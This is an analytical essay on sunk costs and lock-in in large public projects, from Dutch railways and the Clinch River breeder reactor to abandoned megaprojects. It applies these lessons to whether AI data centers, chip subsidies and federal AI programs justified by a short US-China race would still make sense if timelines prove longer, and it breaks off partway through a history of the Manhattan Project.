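# Sunk costs and lock-in in AI data centers, chip subsidies and federal AI programs justified by a race

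## Sunk costs, lock-in and how public projects become hard to stop

Governments and companies are committing very large sums to AI data centers, chip plants and research programs. Part of the case for this spending is the race argument, which holds that a rival will gain a decisive lead unless the money is spent now. It is often combined with short timelines, which are forecasts that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. The argument may well be right, but a chip plant takes years to build and is meant to run for much longer, so there is a fair chance that someone will have to decide what to do with a half-finished project whose original justification has weakened.

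Public officials have faced that decision many times, with canals, railways and reactors, and economists and psychologists have written a lot about how they handle it. A *sunk cost* is money or effort already spent that nobody can recover. *Lock-in* occurs when a project continues although its original case has weakened, because changing course has become too expensive or too politically difficult. Commitments that are hard to undo can also be useful. If the original case holds up, they carry a project through a bad year or a change of government, and private investors may want that assurance before they put in their own money.

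### When to finish a half-built project

Four quantities bear on the choice between finishing and stopping:

- V, the value of the project once finished
- C, the cost still to pay
- S, the salvage value, which is what the unfinished asset is worth in its next best use
- T, the termination charges, such as penalties to contractors and the cost of clearing the site

From today onward, finishing yields V − C and stopping yields S − T, so the owner should finish if V − C is greater. Past spending appears on neither side because neither choice changes it.

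Take a project with $3 billion spent and $7 billion to go, and suppose for the moment that it has no salvage value and no termination charges. If the finished project is worth $6 billion, finishing loses another $1 billion and the owner should stop. If it is worth $8 billion, finishing gains $1 billion and the owner should carry on, even though the whole thing will have cost $10 billion and returned $8 billion. That is a $2 billion loss, but stopping would have meant a $3 billion one. Salvage value and termination charges can reverse either answer (all figures in billions of dollars):

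| Value when finished | Cost to go | Salvage value | Termination charges | Finish | Stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Finish |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Stop |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Finish |

The value needed to justify continuing also falls as money is spent. Before the first payment, this project needed to be worth more than $10 billion. With $9 billion spent and $1 billion to go, it only needs to be worth more than $1 billion. It can therefore make sense to finish a project that should never have been started, so late continuation does not prove a fallacy. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, concede this for some cases, though they think the fallacy is common. They cite an argument by Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf that a person at a bus stop has a sound reason to keep waiting,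 because further waiting raises the chance that the bus will come. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, went further and built a simulation in which decision-makers make no decision errors but still appear to keep funding a losing project.

C, the cost left to pay, is a forecast, often made by people who want the project to go ahead. Suppose the owner of the $8 billion project spends another $3 billion and then learns that $7 billion still remains. Finishing is again the better choice. After three such rounds, the owner has spent $12 billion on something worth $8 billion, though each step looked defensible at the time. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost, and an owner who has seen two estimates prove too low has good reason to distrust the third.

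### What the experiments found

The sunk cost effect is people's greater tendency to continue with something once they have put money, effort or time into it. It is popularly called the Concorde fallacy, after the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Escalation of commitment is the related tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone in. Both concern psychology, which is the most famous of the four sources of lock-in. The others are politics, contracts and the physical nature of the assets.

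*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on escalation. Business students played an executive at a company with falling earnings and chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development. Half were then told that, five years later, their division had done badly while the other had recovered, and half were told the reverse. All of them had a further $20 million to split between the divisions. Students who got bad news put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, into the division they had first picked, compared with 46.0%, about $9 million, among those who got good news. Students who were told that someone else had made the first choice gave less to the failing division, which is why the result came to be explained as self-justification.

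Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending more directly. They asked students to imagine running a company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out one that was faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10%. Another group considered the same competitor, but their company had spent nothing and was deciding whether to put $1 million into such a plane. Only 10 of 60 said it should. Since the low price might have suggested a bad plane, the researchers repeated the second version at $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. That change made the remaining bill ten times larger than in the original scenario, but it is hard to attribute a gap between 85% and 17% to these differences in price alone. In a further pair of groups, students whose company had already spent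 money on the plane also rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41 out of 100 against 34.

Their field experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. This gap was under one ticket per person and reached the usual threshold for significance only on a one-tailed test. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. In one of the questionnaires, students may simply have taken price as a sign of quality. Asked to imagine they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another they expected to enjoy more, and could use only one ticket, 33 of 61 picked the more expensive trip. But when both trips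 were free prizes, 44 of 86 still picked it.

The two researchers offer complementary explanations for why people do this. The first comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Somebody who is already $9 million down feels the loss of a tenth million only slightly, but finds a chance of getting back to zero very attractive. The second is that people don't want to look wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money bought nothing, and people can put off that admission by spending more.

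Later attempts to repeat Staw's result have mostly failed. For *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek obtained the original case materials from Staw and moved the story to advertising and product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the average share reinvested was 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. They also criticize the design of both their experiments and Staw's, because the students could not know which division would earn more in future, so neither choice was a mistake. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) kept Staw's story, translated it into Polish and analyzed 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had made the first decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a set of preregistered replications,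 found partial support for Staw.

The plain sunk cost effect has held up somewhat better. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people do a task to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a strictly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, accounts for only about a third of that.

A minority of people, or perhaps a majority in some framings, will hold on to a bad investment because they paid for it. But the claim that bad news makes people invest *more* when they were responsible for the original decision looks doubtful. None of these experiments included contractors, voters or budget committees. If psychology were the only source of lock-in, having new decision-makers review the numbers would be a fairly good cure.

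### Politics, contracts and specialized assets

The people who gain from a public project are usually easier to identify than the people who pay for it. A $1 billion overrun spread over 100 million households costs each one $10. Hardly anybody will write to a legislator about $10, but the contractor and the town next to the construction site will if hundreds of jobs are at stake. They are part of the project's constituency, meaning the firms, workers, regions and officials who gain from it and will defend it.

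A project's supporters can use its sunk costs to defend it whether or not they find the argument convincing themselves. In November 1981, Congress was about to review funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South. Senator Denton of Alabama argued that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Senator Sasser of Tennessee made the same case. Arkes and Blumer, who quote both, acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but add that they presumably chose this argument because they expected it to persuade.

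Some people plan for this from the start. The same article quotes a nuclear industry executive saying the trick was to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the license, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody would stop it. In the terms of the rule above, this is a plan to shrink C before anybody has examined V. The fallacy theory misses that this works even on a perfectly rational government. Better reasoning can correct a biased decision-maker, but countering a deliberate fait accompli requires having the argument earlier.

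Contracts can raise or lower T. A take-or-pay contract raises it because the buyer must pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, so a buyer who leaves still owes most of the bill. A clawback lowers it by letting a funder demand back money already paid if the recipient has not met the conditions. In the last row of the table, a $2 billion termination charge leads the owner to finish a project that costs $7 billion more and returns $6 billion. The charge is mostly a transfer, but the $1 billion lost by finishing is waste. If the contractor would make less than $1 billion in profit by finishing, both sides could do better by settling for an amount between that profit and $1 billion, and sometimes they do. But a settlement requires an official to approve a large payment with nothing visible to show for it, which is awkward to defend at a hearing.

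Firm contracts can still make sense. A supplier that has to build a plant for just one customer will want protection in case that customer changes its mind, and may not build without it.

Long-lived, specialized assets are hard to abandon because they are worth little in any other use. A half-dug rail tunnel has almost no second use, while the shell of a warehouse has several. Once a specialized plant is complete, it also pays to keep it running on terms that would never have justified building it. Arkes and Blumer illustrate this with Thomas Edison's lamp factory, which was running below capacity in the 1880s. Full production would add 25% to output but only 2% to costs, because so much of the cost was already sunk, so Edison ran the plant full and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than their total cost of production. Edison was right to do this, but by the same reasoning, an industry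 that has built too much will keep producing as long as its income covers its running costs. Its assets will stay in use, with a workforce around them, long after anyone would choose to build more.

### Two Dutch railways

The most detailed attempt to trace lock-in through real public projects is by Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*. They use the word more narrowly than the definition above, for overcommitment to an *inefficient* project, so for them lock-in is bad by definition. Early commitment as such is not; it can force a decision and limit delay. They look for four indicators:

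- **Sunk costs:** decision-makers proceed although the time or money invested so far has not produced results.
- **Need for justification:** support holds firm against contrary information, because backing down would mean losing face.
- **Escalating commitment:** officials fix on one outcome early, make side agreements that assume it, or act for political reasons.
- **Inflexibility and closure of alternatives:** earlier choices have removed other options from consideration.

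Their main finding is that ministers and agencies may pass the point of no return on a project years before a parliament formally decides to build it, when the cost estimate is much lower. The researchers call that earlier moment the real decision to build. Analysts, however, usually measure cost overruns from the estimate on the day of the formal decision.

The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 km from the port of Rotterdam toward Germany. It entered national transport plans in 1990 to address a shortage of rail capacity that officials expected. They never fully considered moving more freight by inland waterway, which one analysis of the decision attributed to fear of weakening political support for the line. In 1992, under heavy criticism, the cabinet ordered more research into whether the country needed the line and, at the same time, started the planning procedure for building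 it. The researchers date the real decision to that moment, although the formal one came in 1996. The chairman of the commission that reviewed the project later remarked, in effect, that the arguments for the line came after the decision to build it.

The other case, HSL-South, is the Dutch part of a high-speed passenger route to Brussels and Paris. It had much more support at the outset, and the lock-in came from abroad. Ministers from four countries agreed in 1986 to develop the network, and international talks settled matters such as a design speed of 300 km/h before the Dutch parliament had much to say. Later none of the arguments for that speed proved accurate. Cantarelli (2011), in *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transport Infrastructure Projects*, the dissertation that includes the study, gives the overruns from each starting point:

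| Project | Estimate in 1992 | Estimate in 1996 | Final cost | Overrun from 1992 | Overrun from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €2.832 billion | €4.138 billion | €4.663 billion | 64.6% | 12.7% |
| HSL-South | €1.423 billion | €3.413 billion | €7.17 billion | 404% | 110% |

The 404% in the second row is partly an artifact, because the budget series for HSL-South stands at €1.423 billion in every year listed from 1973 to 1993, which looks more like a placeholder than an estimate, and all of the figures include inflation. The researchers also had no comparison group of projects that stayed flexible. They chose two large, well-documented projects and searched them for signs of lock-in, and with hindsight one can read almost any firm decision as "closure of alternatives". They do report counterexamples, such as a national transport plan that the government replaced after a poor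 reception.

I think the point about timing survives these objections because it doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Anyone who waited for the formal vote on the Betuweroute to ask whether the line was worth building was about four years late. Officials may not notice the lock-in either. Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee (2022) concluded in *Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects* that decision-makers do not accurately assess the risk of lock-in during that early phase.

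### The breeder reactor at Clinch River

Research programs ought to be easier to stop than railways, because part of their purpose is to find out what doesn't work. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines whether this is true of American programs, with case histories of six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: solar cells, synthetic fuels, the breeder reactor, a supersonic airliner, the space shuttle and communications satellites.

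Linda Cohen explained the verdict in an interview with the journalist Anne Michaud. Only the satellites clearly paid off, though solar cells were a technical success. For Cohen, making no money was not enough to make the other four programs failures. In her view, a government invests in a program, learns from it, and changes it if the news is bad. She considered those four programs failures because the government didn't change them.

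Clinch River, a demonstration reactor in Tennessee, is the clearest example. A breeder reactor turns common uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it burns. In the 1960s this looked valuable because demand for electricity was growing fast, uranium seemed scarce, and the ordinary reactor business was booming. Planners expected a breeder industry by 1990. According to Cohen, none of those three conditions still held by 1975. Work toward the reactor went on for another eight years while the cost estimates kept growing. The program didn't have enough money for everything, so it cut its research, the part that might have been useful later.

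Cohen largely attributes Clinch River's political support to pork-barrel spending, which reached well beyond Tennessee because the project had subcontractors all over the country. She adds that scientists who stay with small projects learn that these don't last long, so they seek safety in size and build up a project until it is "a monster in its own right". She is also wary of programs that rest on a national mood, such as the desire for prestige in the space race or for energy independence after an oil shock, because the mood can change before the research is finished. When the price of oil fell, money for alternative energy "dropped like a rock". Political support can therefore keep a failed demonstration plant going, and losing it can cut off research that deserved to continue. Cohen proposes separating the science budget from the technology development budget, so that a large demonstration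 project can't cover its overruns with money meant for science.

Henry Sokolski, who worked against the reactor as a Senate aide, recounts how it ended in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019). By his account, President Nixon backed the project in 1971 at a projected cost of $400 million, of which electric utilities offered $257 million. A decade later, the projected cost was 20 times higher. Most House members had received public works money for their districts in exchange for their votes, and some feared losing it if they changed sides. The Senate majority leader, Howard Baker, came from Tennessee.

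The coalition broke up anyway. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had promoted the reactor, turned against it after Sokolski pointed out that it was an enormous public works project in the home state of Baker, whom the foundation disliked. An executive at a firm that designed conventional reactors privately offered help, fearing that the subsidies Clinch River needed would lead to the industry being nationalized. In Energy Department tests, concrete exploded on contact with the liquid sodium that was to cool the reactor. Weeks before the vote, the Congressional Budget Office found that a rescue plan based on loan guarantees would only add to the cost. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, and by Sokolski's count all 16 of the deciding votes came from former supporters.

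Sokolski is hardly a neutral narrator, and he plays a large part in his own account. Still, if Cohen is right, the project had lost its economic case by about 1975, and that led to enough votes against it only after its natural allies split. Its estimated cost kept rising, so years of spending had not reduced the amount still needed to finish it.

### Projects that did stop

Other large projects have been abandoned, as Clinch River was. *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) covers 30 large infrastructure projects that their owners abandoned during construction. Eighteen were nuclear power projects, most of them American. They include the two reactors at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina, where work began in 2013 and ended in 2017 at a project cost of $9 billion. The most common main cause was social or political opposition, in 17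 of the 30, followed by financial distress in 11, and nearly every project was abandoned for more than one reason. Governments almost always made the final decision. The exceptions were cases of force majeure, as when the energy company Total suspended a $20 billion gas project in Mozambique after militants attacked a nearby town.

Because the sample contains only abandoned projects, it can't show how often large projects are abandoned, and the researchers call the number of cases limited. It does show that projects can be stopped after construction has begun. It doesn't show whether stopping was the right decision in each case, since a government can abandon a good project.

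Mexico City's new international airport may be an example of a project that was abandoned despite having merit. The $13 billion airport was under construction from 2014 until a political decision ended it in 2018. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2021) studied its history in *What does it take to kill a megaproject?* They argue that politicians justified ending the project by misleadingly presenting it as a case of escalating commitment, and that such a story can succeed even where termination is not rational. They call the tendency to abandon a course of action that has merit "reverse escalation of commitment".

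Opponents of any project that has run over budget can say it throws good money after bad, just as the senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal could say that stopping would be wasteful. Both arguments appeal to money that is already gone. An overrun on a half-built airport matters only as evidence of how far to trust the estimate of the remaining cost. Whether to stop still depends on that cost, on what the finished airport would be worth, and on what the site would sell for, minus termination payments to the contractors.

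## The argument that a short AI race justifies building now

The rule for half-built projects depends on V, the value of the project once finished. The race argument is a claim about V: AI infrastructure will be worth an enormous amount to the country that gets there first, and far less to one that comes second. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI is only a few years away.
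2. The country that develops it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Computing power largely decides which country that will be.
4. A country that delays building will therefore lose the race.
5. So governments should support the building now, and at scale.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to asserting all of this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and writing that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He also wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire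 AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Most officials and companies accept only some of the premises.

### How near is transformative AI?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Trump's officials disagree among themselves, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

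People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best track record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders were slightly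 too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. However, forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

Some forecasts were too slow, but the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was nearly exact. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts it at 40% for the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. On that test, at least, most of the surprise came in 2026.

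The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives much later dates. Its milestone is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, which is too large for a government to ignore. The panel's near-term forecasts also already look slow. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with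 80% success, but a model passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect all of this far sooner. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November they forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the human researchers at AI companies would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The biggest influence on their forecasts was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of help from AI. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions, but most of it looks like real disagreement.

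Even people with short timelines change their forecasts quickly. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. During 2025, he and Lifland had moved their dates later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*. It is good practice to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but nobody can revise a half-built chip plant every quarter. A short timeline is therefore a reason to take the race seriously, but a poor reason to size a project around one date.

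### Whether a lead would last

The argument that a lead would last assumes that AI will do AI research. As Amadori and colleagues explain it, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the leader improves fastest and the gap keeps widening. The leader can then use this advantage to build weapons and defenses that no rival can match. In a pitch deck, Anthropic applied a similar idea to companies, predicting that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

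Followers have kept catching up so far. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes open models consistently closing the gap to the frontier within months. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the world's largest open-weight model (one that anybody can download) in July 2026. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap by illicitly "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on the outputs. If the executives are right, spending more to advance the frontier also gives followers better models to copy.

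That pattern could still break once AI does most of the research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and leading critic of the race story, accepts that such a change is plausible at some point.

The argument also depends on the often unstated premise that the winner can control what it has built, so someone can believe that AI is near without supporting a race. Lifland and colleagues have some of the shortest timelines anywhere, but they doubt this premise. They want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe and that China could probably steal the training recipe.

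The White House relied on a much milder kind of advantage in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan's opening, as quoted in Asia Times, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that advantage with AI no better than today's and could later lose it, so it gives countries a reason to compete over many years but doesn't create a deadline.

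### Computing power and the cost of delay

When the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it acted on the premise that computing power decides the AI race. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), makes the fullest recent case for that premise and for building quickly. They argue that governments can influence computing power more easily than AI's other two inputs, talent and data, because it is the fastest to build up, it has a physical location, and a few companies control its supply.

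By their figures, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with 14% in China, and China probably produced only 1–4% as many AI chips. With a lead that large, it is hard to see how a few months' delay could lose the race, but they argue that the lead is fragile. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, while local opposition to data centers is growing in America.

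They also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center over a 12-year life and compared ten countries. Their main finding is that "time to power", meaning how soon a facility can start running, matters more than any other outside factor they tested:

| Change to a U.S. data center | Loss in life cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
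| State tax incentives removed | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place among the ten, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Much of the data is proprietary, and the researchers say the trends matter more than any single figure.

The loss of $543 million is about 5.5% of the facility's roughly $10 billion value. At full capacity, such a facility earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion in revenue, but the investor keeps about 95% of the project's value because the money still comes in later. Under the race argument, a country that is a year late may lose nearly everything. The Carnegie model can't establish that, since it measures returns to an owner. It does show that companies have a strong reason to build wherever they can start soonest,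 and that a slow country will end up hosting fewer data centers.

### From speed to public money

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a data center that can get online will earn enough without public funds, and that subsidizing its electricity would probably waste money. They prefer faster permits, reformed queues for grid connections and, where a market failure exists, help for manufacturers of scarce parts such as transformers. They want a larger share of the buildout to take place in democracies, but they don't call for a faster buildout overall.

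They are especially wary of long tax breaks. India has offered foreign data center operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible 100-megawatt facility. That rivals the gain from opening a year earlier, but at a high cost to the treasury. They also think it is unwise to lock in such terms for decades when AI may change the economy so quickly. If the race will be decided in the next three years, tax relief in the other 17 does very little to help win it, but it creates a constituency that will want to keep it.

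In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended more federal research money and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies until a few years ago mostly cited the race with China to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. The institute says the same argument has since come to support direct investment, subsidies and export controls. This change matters for lock-in because a subsidized plant is there for decades, whereas Congress can pass a privacy law later.

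### Is China racing?

This argument assumes that a rival is trying to build superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race began largely as a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him calling the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives some evidence. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't made a concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

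The same article documents how companies used the argument in lobbying:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
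- In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

The companies' claims about China are worth checking because the companies can profit from them, particularly as groups with privileged information have exaggerated foreign threats before, as with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The claims could still be true.

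China's ambition is also well documented. A 2017 state plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered it to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese support for the industry since 2014, plus a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticizes the American strategy but agrees that the competition is real.

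There is strong evidence that China is trying to lead in chips and applied AI, but little evidence that its government is sprinting toward AGI. Spending that began in 2014 can hardly have been a response to a race that Americans started to worry about in 2017. But if being first to AGI confers a lasting advantage, a Chinese company could gain it without any plan from Beijing. China may also start racing because Americans keep saying that it already is, a danger that the critics stress. The race would then be real, even if the critics were right about how it began.

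### Which spending depends on short timelines

One way to test a project is to ask whether it would still be worth building if the 2050 date is right and no country gains a decisive lead. Some projects would meet that test.

Supply security is the clearest example. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the leading AI models scores only about 1,150, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, gallium production close to 9,800, and the machines that print leading-edge chips the full 10,000. These inputs make up a small share of the final cost, so losing them altogether would do much more harm than a higher price. A blockade or an export ban would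 hurt whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, so supply security is an argument for the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip plants, even without a short race. Public money can also change the concentration in minerals such as gallium, because it comes from refining capacity rather than geology.

America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Some of this construction will serve existing customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July. Some is a bet on future systems that pays off only if progress stays fast. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the construction is for each purpose.

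| Spending | If transformative AI is decades away |
|---|---|
| A crash program to build AGI | Most of the case disappears |
| Data centers for existing customers | The case holds, and companies can pay for them |
| Data centers sized for much more powerful future AI | The case is weak and the risk of idle capacity is high |
| Domestic chip packaging and mineral refining | The case holds on supply security |
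| Transformers and grid equipment | The case holds, since other users need them too |

Very short timelines can also weaken the case for a new project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, so one approved at the end of 2026 would open at the end of 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have taken over AI research by then. The new chips would still be useful for running the AI systems that do this research, but they would arrive too late to affect who got there first. A data center that opens in 2028 and runs for 12 years would close in 2040, too early to help if the decisive period comes around 2050. The race argument for a new data center is therefore strongest if that period falls roughly between 2029 and the late 2030s. Chip plants take longer to build, so for them the period would have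 to start later.

### Why the argument survives missed dates

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. Such a miss is weak evidence about whether the race is real. By Todd's count, company leaders' predictions have tended to come true up to a year late, so a reasonable person may respond to a miss by expecting a later date. Believers can then argue that the extra year is a chance to build more before the finish, though they would have called the race urgent if the date had held. They can also use either kind of news about China to support their case, treating a strong Chinese model as evidence that the lead is slipping and a weak one as a reason to press the lead.

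Politicians can also drop a premise and keep the conclusion. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said it showed how competitive the race was and that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. Krishnan rejects the premise that AGI is imminent, which gave the original argument its deadline. The administration still wants to win, but for Sacks winning now means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Transformer calls this a race for "diffusion", meaning the spread of American hardware, software and standards. This may be a sensible trade policy, but the race has no defined end, so there is no date after which anyone would have to admit that the money was unnecessary.

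The critics have a similar problem. Anyone who believes that American talk created the race can treat each new Chinese program as a reaction to that talk, so no amount of Chinese spending would count against the theory.

Both sides could make their claims easier to test by saying beforehand what would change their minds. A supporter who expects a lasting lead could agree to scale back if Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2029, despite running on far fewer chips. A critic could agree that the race is real if Beijing starts pooling the country's computing power for a single AGI project.

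## The Manhattan Project after 1944 and the missile gap

In 2024, a commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI, but the original project was a race against a rival that had barely started. The United States began it because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, the United States had spent a little over half of what the project would cost by the end of 1945. It had good evidence by then that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but it continued until it had one. In 1961, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared, but they still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Both cases look like lock-in, but officials also had other reasons to continue, some of them good.

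### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American program. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

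British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat the question as settled while reports kept coming in that Germany had enough raw material. His caution is hard to fault, given what a German bomb would have meant. Still, he was asking for proof that Germany was not building a bomb, which the Allies could hardly get without occupying the country.

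The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies to seize German papers, laboratories and researchers. According to Houghton's dissertation, the team set up in Naples in December 1943 but then had to wait because the army was stuck short of Rome. Its breakthrough came at Strasbourg in November 1944, when its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Years later he called the Strasbourg papers "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

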